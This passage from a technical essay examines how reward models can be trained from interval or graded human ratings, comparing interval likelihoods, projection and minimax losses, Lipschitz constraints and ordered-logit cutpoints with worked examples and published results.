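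If $g$ has the same value for every $s$ in the range, it moves outside the integral, leaving $\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)$. If $g$ also does not depend on the reward function, it can be ignored in training. Statisticians call this assumption independent censoring. It means that the bounds carry no information about the latent score beyond the fact that it lies between them. *Boosting methods for interval-censored data with regression and classification* (2026) describes the assumption as standard practice. It is plausible for a fixed schedule of medical check-ups or for thresholds that software picks at random, but much less plausible for bounds that raters choose themselves.

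With independent censoring, normal errors and enough variation in the bounds, the data identify both $r$ and $\sigma$. Suppose software asks many raters whether answer A deserves less than 6, and asks others whether it deserves less than 9. If 15.9% say yes to the first question and 97.7% to the second, then

$$\frac{6 - r}{\sigma} = -1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{9-r}{\sigma} = 2,$$

which gives $r = 7$ and $\sigma = 1$. With the first question alone, $r = 8$ and $\sigma = 2$ would fit equally well. Cameron and James used this kind of variation in *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys* (1987). Their surveys asked people whether they would pay a stated amount, and changing the amount from person to person let them estimate the size of the errors separately from the effects of other variables.

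The solution also depends on knowing the numbers 6 and 9. An (1996) notes in *Semiparametric Estimation of Willingness to Pay Distributions* that models of discrete choices generally identify the underlying distribution only up to a scale factor, and that known money amounts supply the missing scale. Numerical bounds do the same for rewards, so rescaling all the rewards changes the fit. The bounds also fix the level of the rewards, which Bradley–Terry comparisons leave open. Moving A's reward from 7.5 to 17.5 increases the loss from 0.14 to 39 because the bounds stay at 6 and 9.

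An interval likelihood can therefore be used to estimate the reward differences needed for reinforcement learning, in points on the raters' scale. But the accuracy of these estimates depends on how accurate the assumptions about the errors and the bounds are.

### Where the ordering of A and B comes from

Suppose each answer has one range, $\sigma$ is fixed, and the model can give each answer any reward. The loss for each answer is then lowest at the midpoint of its range, so the fitted rewards are 7.5 for A, 6 for B and 2.5 for C. The model ranks A above B, although their ranges allow either order. Midpoint regression would give the same result.

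The ranking comes from the assumption that errors follow the same distribution for both answers. For this pair, that distribution doesn't have to be normal, because both of A's bounds are higher than B's and any shared distribution with a single peak puts A between 1 and 2 points ahead. But if errors could only raise A's score and only lower B's, the order could reverse. If those errors were exponentially distributed, for example, the most likely rewards would be 6 for A and 7 for B.

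When one range lies inside another, the order of the two answers can depend on the shape of the errors, even if that shape is the same for both. Take a fourth answer, D, with the range [3, 10]. Its midpoint is 6.5, so D ranks above B if the errors are normal. If the errors are instead normal on a logarithmic scale, the most likely reward is the geometric mean of the bounds. That is 5.5 for D and 5.9 for B, so the same ratings now put B ahead.

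More ratings can make such a ranking look better supported than it is. If 1,600 raters all repeat the ranges for A and B, the model with $\sigma = 1$ estimates that A is 1.5 points ahead, with a standard error of only 0.05.

However, unanimous ranges conflict with $\sigma = 1$. If A's reward were 7.5, about 13% of latent scores would lie outside [6, 9]. A developer who estimates $\sigma$ from the data will find that smaller values fit better. The table shows the loss for A's range as $\sigma$ decreases.

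| Reward $r$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.84 | 3.78 | 53.2 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6.5 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 7.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the probability of the range approaches 1 for a reward strictly inside it, 1/2 for a reward on a bound, and 0 for a reward outside. All rewards strictly between 6 and 9 therefore have the same likelihood in the limit, and the midpoint is no longer preferred. Rewards of 6.2 for A and 6.8 for B then fit as well as 7.5 and 6. Which answer gets the higher reward no longer depends on the likelihood but on details such as where training started.

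Raters who contradict each other prevent this collapse. If one rater gives an answer [6, 7] and another gives it [8, 9], no reward lies in both ranges, and the likelihood is highest at $r = 7.5$ and $\sigma \approx 0.95$. But many reward-model datasets have only one rating per answer, and a large network may be able to fit a reward inside every training range. Letting $\sigma$ vary by answer makes that easier. A developer can guard against the collapse by setting a minimum for $\sigma$, estimating it from answers with several ratings, or checking the loss on ranges held out from training. The held-out loss would make the problem easy to spot, because a model with $\sigma = 0.1$ that misses a range by one point has a loss above 50 on that range.

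### Estimating without a noise model

Turnbull's estimator avoids assuming a shape for the errors. It finds the distribution of latent scores that makes the observed ranges most probable. Suppose three raters give the same answer the ranges [5, 7], [6, 9] and [8, 9]. The estimator puts probability only on the scores that fit the most ranges, which are those in [6, 7] and [8, 9]. A score between 5 and 6 fits only the first range, while a score between 6 and 7 fits the first two.

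The algorithm starts with a guess, such as 80% for [6, 7] and 20% for [8, 9]. It assigns the first rating to [6, 7] and the third to [8, 9], then splits the second between them in the current proportions. The new share for [6, 7] is the average of the three, (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 60%. The next two rounds give 53% and 51%, and the share settles at 50%. An notes that Turnbull's 1974 algorithm did not cover overlapping ranges like these, but later versions do.

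The result doesn't specify where the probability lies within each interval, so the average latent score could be anywhere from 7 to 8. If every rater gives answer A [6, 9] and answer B [5, 7], the estimator puts all the probability in those ranges but doesn't determine which answer scores higher. It also can't score a new answer, because it doesn't use any features of the text.

An's own method is a compromise that includes the effects of other variables without assuming a shape for the distribution. An shows that the likelihood depends on the distribution only at the bounds that appear in the data, so the data cannot determine the distribution's shape between those bounds or beyond the highest one.

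### Evidence from payment cards

The best-known comparison of an interval likelihood with midpoint regression comes from environmental economics. A payment card lists amounts of money, and respondents mark the most they would pay for something, such as better fishing. Their true maximum lies between the marked amount and the next higher amount on the card. In *OLS versus ML estimation of non-market resource values* (1989), Cameron and Huppert analysed the same card data with least squares on the midpoints and with an interval likelihood. They concluded that using midpoints can bias the estimated effects of variables and the estimated total value, depending on the card's design.

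A card used by Kerr (2001), in *Contingent Valuation Elicitation Effects*, illustrates one cause of bias in midpoints. Kerr asked students at Lincoln University in New Zealand how large a fee increase they would accept to have lectures on videotape. The shortest card had a gap from $90 to $300, with a midpoint of $195. According to Kerr's fitted curve, half of the students in that gap would pay less than about $140. The midpoint is too high because most answers lie near the lower bound. Ranges on a 0–10 scale are less uneven, so the bias is probably smaller there.

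One weakness of the interval likelihood is that its results depend on the assumed distribution. Kerr's model gave a median of $16 and a mean of $149 for the short card. Based on the percentages Kerr reports, the mean would be $23 if everyone paid the lower bound of their range. It would be $71 if everyone paid the upper bound and the one student above $300 paid exactly $300. For the mean to reach $149, that student would have to accept a fee increase of more than $11,000. The estimated mean therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed tail of the distribution, where there are hardly any data.

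Kerr found little benefit from dividing the cards more finely. Cards with 5, 9 and 14 divisions between $1 and $300 gave similar precision, and their means and medians did not differ significantly.

A distribution that fits a set of ranges better doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the average. In *On using interval response data in experimental economics*, McDonald, Stoddard and Walton (2018) fitted several distributions to the same ranges from 268 Danes, whose choices between earlier and later payments put bounds on their discount rates, the yearly return they required for waiting. The average rate was 28.3% with normal errors and 27.9% with a generalised gamma distribution, which fitted much better. A third distribution also fitted better than the normal but gave 51.1%, because of its thick upper tail.

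The effects of individual variables were more stable. Longer education lowered the discount rate by 9 points under the normal model and 11 under the generalised gamma, and retirement raised it by 12 and 11 respectively. This suggests that the choice of noise model may affect a reward model's rankings less than it affects the sizes of its rewards, although discount rates are only loosely comparable to the quality of chatbot answers.

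### Neural networks trained on interval-censored data

Recent work applies interval likelihoods to neural networks, mostly to predict when a disease begins. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues call the area underexplored in *Interpretable Deep Regression Models with Interval-Censored Failure Time Data* (2025). Their training method alternates between estimating the missing information and updating the network, much like the best-guess form of the gradient above.

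*ICODEN* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume a particular distribution. Its network predicts the hazard, the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it, and a numerical solver turns the hazard into a probability for each interval. The loss is again the negative logarithm of that probability. In simulations with 1,000 training examples, the method remained accurate as the number of input variables grew to 300. It was also applied to studies of Alzheimer's disease and age-related macular degeneration, with hundreds to more than a thousand genetic variables.

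A flexible network could replace the normal distribution in a reward model too. *Convergence Rates for Neural-Network Estimation with Current-Status Data* (2026) studies the simplest case, in which each example records only whether a value is below a known threshold. The network takes the threshold as an input and estimates the probability that the value is below it. In a reward model, it would learn the distribution of latent scores for an answer over the range the thresholds cover. The thresholds must vary and be independent of the latent score given the answer, so software would have to choose them.

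A model trained with an interval likelihood did poorly in one broad comparison, but the choice of test score and problems with that particular model may explain the result more than the likelihood does. *Interval Regression* (Nguyen and Hocking, 2025) tested seven models on 39 datasets with interval labels. The only one trained with an interval likelihood, a tree-based model from the XGBoost library, came first on 4 datasets and last on 12. A small neural network trained on squared distance from the range came first on 9. The test score was also squared distance from the range, which favoured the models trained on it. The XGBoost model also works only with positive numbers, so the researchers had to transform the data, and some of its predictions came out near minus one million.

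All of these methods are hard to evaluate when nobody knows the exact values. For real patients, Wang, Zeng and colleagues report how often the predicted median falls outside the observed interval and how far it is from the nearest bound. A developer could use the same measures on held-out ratings, but couldn't use them to check whether A and B are in the right order, because rewards of 7.5 and 6 fall inside the two ranges, and so do rewards of 6.2 and 6.8, which reverse the order.

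## How do partial-label losses fit a reward model?

Partial-label losses treat a range as a set of candidate scores and compare the model's reward with that set. Unlike an interval likelihood, they don't require an assumed distribution for the raters' errors. A developer can train the reward towards the midpoint of the range, penalise only rewards outside it, or minimise the largest error between the reward and any score inside it.

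### Three losses for one range

Let $r$ be the model's reward for an answer that was rated with the range $[l,u]$. The range has midpoint $c = (l+u)/2$ and width $w = u - l$.

Midpoint regression minimises $|r - c|$ or $(r-c)^2$. Cheng and colleagues compare the midpoint with the two bounds as a training target. If every score in the range is equally likely, the midpoint differs from the latent score by $w/4$ on average and $w/2$ at most, while either bound differs from it by $w/2$ on average and $w$ at most. Nguyen and Hocking advise against midpoints because they discard the width and don't exist for ranges with only one bound. The second objection matters less on a 0–10 scale, where "at least 8" can become [8, 10].

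The projection loss is the distance from the reward to the nearest score in the range:

$$\pi(r,l,u) = \min_{s \in [l,u]} |r-s| = \max(0,\,l-r) + \max(0,\,r-u).$$

Gradient descent raises the reward when it is below the range and lowers it when it is above. The gradient is zero inside the range.

The worst-case loss uses the farthest score instead of the nearest:

$$\rho(r,l,u) = \max_{s \in [l,u]} |r-s|.$$

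The farthest score is always one of the bounds. If $r$ is below the midpoint, that bound is $u$, and the loss is $u - r = (c-r) + w/2$. If $r$ is above the midpoint, it is $l$, and the loss is $r - l = (r-c) + w/2$. In both cases,

$$\rho(r,l,u) = |r-c| + \frac{w}{2}.$$

The rater chose the range's width $w$, so training can't change $w/2$. Minimising the worst-case absolute loss is therefore the same as midpoint regression with absolute error, as Pukdee and colleagues point out. The table shows the three losses for answer A, whose range is [6, 9].

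| Reward $r$ | Midpoint (absolute) | Projection | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |

Averaging a prediction's distances to the two bounds of a range gives a different method depending on whether the distances are absolute or squared. For a predicted reward $r$ and a range with midpoint $c$ and width $w$, the average absolute distance equals the projection loss plus $w/2$, so it leads to the same model as the projection loss. The average squared distance equals $(r-c)^2 + w^2/4$, so it leads to the same model as squared midpoint regression. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish, averaging absolute distances gave a mean squared error of 4.81 with the widest ranges. Averaging squared distances gave 7.77, the same as squared midpoint regression.

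A margin can also change the result. *Maximum Margin Interval Trees* (2017) fits decision trees with linear and squared forms of the projection loss. In the version that Nguyen and Hocking describe, the penalty starts $\epsilon$ inside each bound, with $\epsilon = 1$ by default. For A, this shrinks the penalty-free region from [6, 9] to [7, 8]. For B, whose range is [5, 7], only a reward of exactly 6 has no penalty. With the default margin, A therefore ranks above B, although the ratings don't determine their order.

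The projection loss also works for partial labels with gaps. *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (Cabannes, Rudi and Bach, 2020) takes the smallest loss over any set of candidate labels and proves that this method is statistically consistent, meaning it approaches the best model as the data grow. For the partial label {2, 9}, where the score depends on whether a cited court case exists, the loss is the smaller of $|r-2|$ and $|r-9|$. Averaging the two candidates would give 5.5, a score the rater has ruled out. But the smallest loss is zero at both 2 and 9, so gradient descent ends at 2 if the reward starts at 5 and at 9 if it starts at 6.

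### When the projection loss recovers the latent score

The projection loss is zero for every reward within a single range. When an answer's ranges differ, the loss can narrow down its score, because only rewards in their overlap have zero loss on all of them.

Cheng and colleagues use the ambiguity degree to express whether the ranges vary enough. For an answer $x$ with latent score $y$, it is

$$\lambda = \sup_{x,\; y' \neq y} \Pr\big(y' \in [l,u] \mid x\big),$$

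the highest probability that any particular wrong score $y'$ lies in the same range as the latent score. Their theorem makes three assumptions: the range always contains the latent score, some model in the chosen class predicts every latent score exactly, and $\lambda$ is below 1. Under these assumptions, the model with the lowest expected projection loss is the same one that exact scores would identify.

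In the proof, the correct model has zero loss because its predictions are inside every range, so any other model that minimizes the loss must also have zero loss. If that model were wrong about some answer, its wrong score would have to lie in every range that the answer could receive, and the third assumption excludes this. A further theorem shows that, for model classes of limited complexity, the trained model's expected projection loss approaches the minimum at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of ranges. This limits how far rewards fall outside the ranges, but it does not limit how far they are from the latent scores.

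The paper's procedure for collecting such ranges sets a maximum width $q$. Software draws two bounds at random and discards them if they are more than $q$ apart. Otherwise, it asks an annotator whether the true value lies between them and keeps the range only if the annotator says yes. Every range that contains the true value and is no wider than $q$ is then equally likely, with density $2/q^2$.

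The procedure needs many questions because, by the paper's formula, the chance of a yes is only $q/(2R+q)$, where $R$ is the length of the scale. On a 0–10 scale with $q = 4$, that is 1 in 6. The procedure discards each "no", even though a "no" also gives a partial label, one with a gap.

Each of these ranges includes a wrong score at distance $d$ from the latent score with probability $(1-d/q)^2$. With $q=4$, this is 25% for a score 2 points away and 77% for one half a point away. The probability approaches 1 as $d$ approaches zero, so the ambiguity degree, read literally, is 1 even for the paper's own procedure. The theorem still holds because its proof only requires that no single wrong score is always in the range. But close scores take many ranges to separate. Ten independent ranges would fail to rule out a score half a point away about 7% of the time, and a score 0.1 points away about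 60% of the time.

The weaker requirement also fails in Pukdee and colleagues' fixed-distance case. Every range there runs from $\epsilon$ below to $\epsilon$ above the latent score, so the ranges for an answer always contain the same wrong scores. Suppose $\epsilon = 1$ and two answers have latent scores of 7 and 6. Every rater then gives the first answer [6, 8] and the second [5, 7]. A model that assigns them rewards of 6.2 and 6.8 has zero projection loss, even though it reverses their order.

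Midpoint regression would recover both scores exactly in this case, because each latent score is at the centre of its range. It also works when the scores are central only on average. The projection loss works when the bounds vary around the latent score. A developer who has only the ranges can't check where the latent scores lie within them.

Pukdee and colleagues argue that an ambiguity degree below 1 is unlikely in practice. They suggest measuring an ambiguity radius instead, which is the furthest a score can be from any answer's latent score while still lying in every range that answer could receive. In the fixed-distance example, the radius is $\epsilon$. Zero projection loss then guarantees a reward within $\epsilon$ of the latent score, which may be accurate enough for some purposes but doesn't determine which of two answers is better when their latent scores are close.

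### Narrowing a range with its neighbours

Even when an answer has only one range, the ranges of similar answers can help if the reward can't change too quickly from one answer to the next. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le K\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. The norm on the right is the distance between the model's numerical representations of the two answers. If the reward of $x'$ lies in $[l', u']$, the reward of $x$ must lie between $l' - K\lVert x-x'\rVert$ and $u' + K\lVert x-x'\rVert$. Pukdee and colleagues apply this rule to every neighbour and keep only the scores that satisfy all the resulting bounds.

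For example, suppose a fifth answer, E, has the range [8, 9], and the model represents each answer by a single number: 0 for E, 1 for A and 3 for B. With $K = 0.5$, A must score at least 7.5, because E scores at least 8 and is one unit away. A can score at most 8, because B scores at most 7 and is two units away. The table gives the narrowed ranges for several values of $K$.

| $K$ | A | B | E | Better of A and B |
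|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [6, 9] | [5, 7] | [8, 9] | open |
| 1 | [7, 9] | [5, 7] | [8, 9] | A, or a tie |
| 0.5 | [7.5, 8] | [6.5, 7] | [8, 8.5] | A |
| 0.25 | none | none | none | no function fits |

In the last row, the reward can change by only 0.75 between E and B, but their ranges are at least 1 point apart.

The ratings are the same in every row, so the choice of $K$ determines whether A must be better. That choice is hard to justify for chatbot answers. One wrong character can break a program, so two answers that look almost identical may deserve very different scores. A language model might represent them far apart, but a developer can't assume that it will.

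The narrowing leads to a bound on the average error. If the model class contains the correct function and training minimises the absolute projection loss on $n$ ranges, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for any $\tau > 0$,

$$\text{error} \le \underbrace{E[\text{narrowed width}]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \tau + \frac{C_\delta\,\Gamma(\tau)}{\sqrt n}.$$

$C_\delta$ doesn't depend on $n$ and grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. $\Gamma(\tau)$ is large when few neighbours imply bounds within $\tau$ of the tightest ones. More data shrinks the last term, and we can make $\tau$ as small as we like, but the first term remains. The average narrowed width in the example is 2 points for $K=2$, about 1.7 for $K=1$ and 0.5 for $K=0.5$.

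A smaller $K$ may exclude the correct function, as the last row of the table shows. To allow for this, Pukdee and colleagues give a second bound, which adds the error of the best function in the class, plus a multiple of that error that doesn't disappear with more data. They recommend tuning $K$ on a validation set to balance the two effects. A developer with no exact scores could only measure projection loss on that set, and a lower projection loss doesn't always mean a lower error. If A's latent score is 9, a reward of 6 has zero projection loss and an error of 3, while a reward of 9.5 has a loss of 0.5 and an error of 0.5.

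Real models also rarely fit every range perfectly. With $K=1$, a model that fits every range perfectly scores A at least as high as B. But a model could score E 7.7, A 6.7 and B 7, which ranks B above A. It misses E's range by 0.3, for an average loss of 0.1 over the three answers. The theory accounts for such errors by widening each narrowed range by an amount that depends on the average loss. In this example, the widening lowers A's lower bound from 7 to 6.7.

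### Minimax over models that fit

The plain worst-case loss considers every score in a range, including scores that no model consistent with the other ranges would give. Pukdee and colleagues propose a narrower worst case:

$$\min_{r}\; \max_{r' \in \mathcal{F}_0} E\,|r(x) - r'(x)|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models in the class that have zero projection loss.

Suppose two raters rate the same answer [0, 7] and [6, 8]. A model must assign the answer one reward, and only rewards from 6 to 7 fit both ranges. The narrower minimax gives 6.5, the centre of that overlap. Midpoint regression with squared error averages the midpoints, 3.5 and 7, to get 5.25, which is below the second range. The paper proves that the error of midpoint regression can be arbitrarily large in cases where the narrower minimax has none.

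The inner maximum has no simple formula, so the researchers approximate it in two ways. The first is to train two networks against each other. One is trained to match the other's outputs, while the other is trained to move its outputs away and is penalized when they leave the ranges. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

The second approach first trains several networks with the projection loss, then uses their outputs as targets, called pseudo-labels, for a final network. The final network minimises either its largest total loss against any one network's pseudo-labels or its average loss across all the networks' pseudo-labels. With five networks, as in the experiments, this takes about six times as much computation as ordinary training. Under absolute loss, the averaging version pushes the final network's output for each answer toward the median of the five networks'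 outputs, so its ordering of A and B depends on the outputs those five training runs happened to produce.

### Tests on generated ranges

Neither paper tested its methods on reward data. Both started with datasets of exact values, used software to replace those values with ranges, and measured how well the trained models predicted the original values.

Cheng and colleagues used nine datasets. AgeDB and IMDB-WIKI contain photographs of people with their ages, STS-B contains pairs of sentences rated for similarity, and the other six are tables of measurements. They compared the projection loss with training on the midpoint or either bound, and with four methods that predict a whole interval. The table gives the mean absolute error for some of the datasets. The midpoint column shows the best result from three loss functions.

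| Dataset | Maximum width | Exact labels | Midpoint | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB | 30 | 7.82 | 8.38 | 8.36 |
| AgeDB | 70 | 7.82 | 9.53 | 8.92 |
| IMDB-WIKI | 80 | 8.38 | 9.70 | 9.39 |
| STS-B | 3 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| STS-B | 5 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Abalone | 40 | 1.46 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| Concrete | 80 | 4.97 | 7.35 | 5.71 |
| Power plant | 70 | 3.71 | 4.94 | 3.96 |

The projection loss helped most on tables with very wide ranges, where it came close to training on exact labels. STS-B is the dataset most similar to reward modelling, because its targets are averages of human ratings of text. On STS-B, the projection loss had almost no advantage, and at a maximum width of 4 it did slightly worse than the midpoint (0.93 against 0.92).

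With unlimited data, squared midpoint regression should also converge to the right answer. Under the paper's procedure, ranges are symmetric around the true value on average, so the errors in the midpoints cancel out. The midpoint's weaker results here probably come from noisy targets in a limited sample, or from corrections to impossible ranges, such as those that included negative ages.

Pukdee and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets with a small neural network. The width of each range and the position of the true value inside it were both random. The table shows the mean absolute error over ten runs.

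| Dataset | Projection | Plain worst case | Two networks | Pseudo-labels, largest loss | Pseudo-labels, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Airfoil | 2.46 | 2.65 | 3.41 | 3.31 | 2.42 |
| Concrete | 5.75 | 7.34 | 6.23 | 5.86 | 5.43 |
| Housing | 5.17 | 6.88 | 5.42 | 5.07 | 5.05 |
| Power plant | 3.40 | 3.47 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Averaging over pseudo-labels was best or joint best on every dataset, but it was only slightly better than the projection loss, which takes much less compute. The plain worst-case loss, which amounts to midpoint regression, did badly on the Concrete and Housing datasets.

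The results depended on where the true value fell within the range. The plain worst-case loss did best when the value stayed in the middle 40% of the range. The projection and pseudo-label methods did better when the value was often near one bound or the other, and worse when it was always near the same bound. Extending every range by half its width at each end made these methods less accurate than the plain worst-case loss, although the ranges still contained the true value. Raters who add a safety margin could therefore make the projection loss less useful, even if every range they give is correct.

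A separate experiment tested smoothness on 18 tabular datasets. The researchers rescaled the targets to a standard deviation of 100 and generated ranges up to 50 wide. They compared an ordinary network with a Lipschitz network, which uses spectral normalisation to limit how quickly its output can change. Both used the projection loss. The Lipschitz network had a significantly lower error on 14 of the 18 datasets.

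"Significantly" here means only that error bars of one standard error, from five runs, did not overlap, which is a fairly weak standard. The size of the improvement varied widely. On a dataset about superconductors the error fell from 1.46 to 0.54, but on one about airline delays only from 39.08 to 38.97. On a dataset about graphics processors, the ordinary network was clearly better, with an error of 25.1 against the Lipschitz network's 29.8. The Lipschitz network also had an extra setting to tune, with six possible values.

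The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of loss. In Nguyen and Hocking's comparison on 39 datasets, a forest of interval trees came first on 15, more than any other model. Cheng and colleagues found that their neural network beat single interval trees on all five tabular datasets they tested.

### Ranges from several experts

*Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Multi-Expert Interval Targets* (Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) uses ranges from real experts. The data cover 404 satellite scenes of sea ice, charted independently by up to three national ice services. Their analysts record how much of the sea is covered by ice, using standard codes that can stand for ranges.

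The method spreads probability evenly over each expert's range, gives the experts equal weight, and trains a network to predict the combined distribution. Its variance has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{w_i^2}{12}}_{\text{within ranges}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - \bar c)^2}_{\text{between experts}},$$

where $w_i$ and $c_i$ are the width and midpoint of expert $i$'s range, $N$ is the number of experts, and $\bar c$ is the average midpoint. If two raters both give an answer [6, 9], the first part is 0.75 and the second is 0. If one gives [6, 7] and the other [8, 9], the first is about 0.08 and the second is 1. The absolute projection loss hides this disagreement. In the second case it is equally low for every reward from 7 to 8, including 7.5, which both raters ruled out.

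The network's mean absolute error was 31% lower than that of a model trained on single values, and the network also beat the interval-regression methods in the comparison. These results are encouraging for real ranges, but the method again assumes something about where scores lie. The 11/12 probability that A is better than B comes from spreading probability evenly over their ranges.

### What decides the order of A and B

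If A is rated [6, 9] and B is rated [5, 7], the projection loss is zero for a reward model that scores A at 8 and B at 6, and also for one that scores A at 6.2 and B at 6.8. Since the loss is the same for both models, other parts of the training process determine which one is learned.

Initialisation is one factor that determines where in its range a reward ends up. If the model can adjust each reward separately, gradient descent stops changing a reward once it enters its range, so if A starts at 6.2 and B at 6.8, both stay there. The starting values can even change the ranking, as with answer D, whose range of [3, 10] contains B's. If D and B both start at 4, D stays at 4 while B rises to 5, so B ranks higher. If both start at 8, D stays at 8 while B falls to 7, so D ranks higher.

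Regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler models or smaller numbers, can also determine the order. A penalty that pulls rewards towards zero selects the lowest reward in each range, 6 for A, 5 for B and 3 for D. One that pulls them towards 8 selects 8 for A, 7 for B and 8 for D, which reverses the order of B and D.

The function class matters too. Suppose answers A, B and C are 300, 330 and 100 words long. A model that looks only at length could use the formula

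$$r = 0.2 + 0.02 \times \text{number of words}.$$

The model would give A a reward of 6.2, B 6.8 and C 2.2. All three rewards are inside the raters' ranges, so the projection loss is zero, but the model ranks B above A only because B is longer.

A developer can look for this problem by training several models from different starting points. Pukdee and colleagues did this with ten networks to estimate how much the predictions of well-fitting models can vary. If such models rank A and B differently, the ranges and the chosen function class don't determine the order. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because ten similar networks may share a bias. Only a test over all admissible models would rule out a reversal.

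Accurate predictions on average don't guarantee the right order either. If the latent scores are 6.6 for A and 6.4 for B, rewards of 6.4 and 6.6 reverse the order with an average error of only 0.2, while rewards of 8.6 and 8.4 preserve it with an average error of 2. An error on each answer of less than half the gap between the latent scores would guarantee the right order, but a bound on the average error doesn't limit the error on any particular answer. Both papers report average errors, and Cheng and colleagues also report correlations with the true values, but neither paper measures how often a model ranks a pair correctly.

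## How do reward models already handle coarse ratings and graded comparisons?

Developers usually collect human judgements as categories, such as four stars out of five or "slightly better", rather than as numerical ranges. Each category is a range with unknown endpoints, either for one latent score or for the difference between two. The usual methods for such data are closely related to the interval likelihood, and several research groups have tried them on human ratings.

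### Ordered logit with learned cutpoints

The standard model is ordered logit. It assumes that the rater's latent score is the reward $r$ plus a random error with a logistic distribution, which has a bell shape much like the normal. On a five-star scale, four cutpoints $\zeta_1 < \dots < \zeta_4$ divide the latent scores into five ranges. The probability of $k$ stars is

$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - r) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - r), \qquad \zeta_0 = -\infty,\ \zeta_5 = \infty.$$

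With cutpoints at −3, −1, 1 and 3, an answer with a reward of 1.5 gets four stars 44% of the time, three stars 30% of the time and five stars 18% of the time.

This is the interval likelihood with logistic instead of normal errors, and cutpoints instead of the rater's own bounds. Training has to estimate the cutpoints together with the rewards. For example, if raters rarely give five stars, the fitted top cutpoint is higher.

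When the cutpoints are learned, adding ten to every reward and every cutpoint leaves the probabilities unchanged, so star ratings can't determine the level of the rewards as the endpoints of a range like 6 to 9 do. The rewards are also in units of the raters' random error, not points on a scale.

### "Slightly better" as a range for the difference

Afsharrad and colleagues apply ordered logit to graded comparisons. Their data come from HelpSteer2 and its successor, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators compare two answers and choose one of six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. In both datasets, the final grade is the rounded average of the three closest judgements. Disagreement between annotators can therefore produce a seventh grade, 0, which they could not choose themselves.

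Let $d$ be the reward of one answer minus the reward of the other. The model places cutpoints on $d$ at $\pm\zeta_1$, $\pm\zeta_2$ and $\pm\zeta_3$, so that "slightly better" means a difference between $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$:

$$P(\text{level } 0) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - d) - \sigma(-\zeta_1 - d),$$
$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - d) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - d),$$
$$P(\text{much better}) = 1 - \sigma(\zeta_3 - d).$$

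The likelihood loss is the negative log probability of the recorded grade. The cutpoints are symmetric around zero, so swapping the two answers only reverses the grade. The paper also tests an asymmetric version with six separate cutpoints.

Its other loss, the all-threshold loss, adds up a penalty for every cutpoint:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \sum_{\zeta \text{ below the grade}} -\log\sigma(d - \zeta) \;+ \sum_{\zeta \text{ above the grade}} -\log\sigma(\zeta - d).$$

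A difference that is wrong by several grades is on the wrong side of several cutpoints and incurs a large penalty for each. The paper's printed formula places $\zeta_1$ above "slightly better", which would give that grade the same target range as level 0. The version here agrees with the likelihood.

Both losses need a penalty on the cutpoints. Suppose $d = 1.25$ for a pair marked "slightly better", with $\zeta_1 = 0.5$ and $\zeta_2 = 2$. That grade then has a probability of 36%. Multiplying the difference and the cutpoints by ten raises the probability to 99.9%, although the model has learned nothing new about the answers. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in its correct range, scaling up its rewards and cutpoints always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The interval likelihood degenerates in the same way when $\sigma$ shrinks towards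 zero, because shrinking the errors is equivalent to enlarging the rewards and cutpoints.

Without a penalty, the cutpoints and rewards grew throughout training, so the paper adds $\lambda\sum\zeta^2$ to the loss, which stops the growth. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 5 worked, while smaller ones led to instability. $\lambda$ therefore helps determine how far apart the rewards are when a model can fit nearly all of its training grades. The choice of $\lambda$ matters to developers who plan to use reinforcement learning, because the size of the gaps affects the final policy.

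### The losses it replaces

Developers already had three ways of using grades, all of which adapt the Bradley–Terry loss. Here $d$ is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other:

$$\text{Margin: } -\log\sigma(d - m) \qquad \text{Scaled: } -m\log\sigma(d)$$
$$\text{Soft label: } -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Meta's researchers tried the margin loss for Llama 2, with $m$ between 0 and 3 depending on the grade. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2, using weights of 1, 2 and 3. Apple's soft-label loss treats each grade as a probability that the preferred answer is better, such as 0.75 for "slightly better".

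The table compares the losses for a pair marked "slightly better". The ordinal losses use cutpoints at ±0.5, ±2 and ±4, chosen for illustration.

| Difference $d$ | Ordered logit | All-threshold | Margin ($m=1$) | Scaled ($m=1$) | Soft label ($p=0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 1.74 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
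| 6 | 4.27 | 6.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

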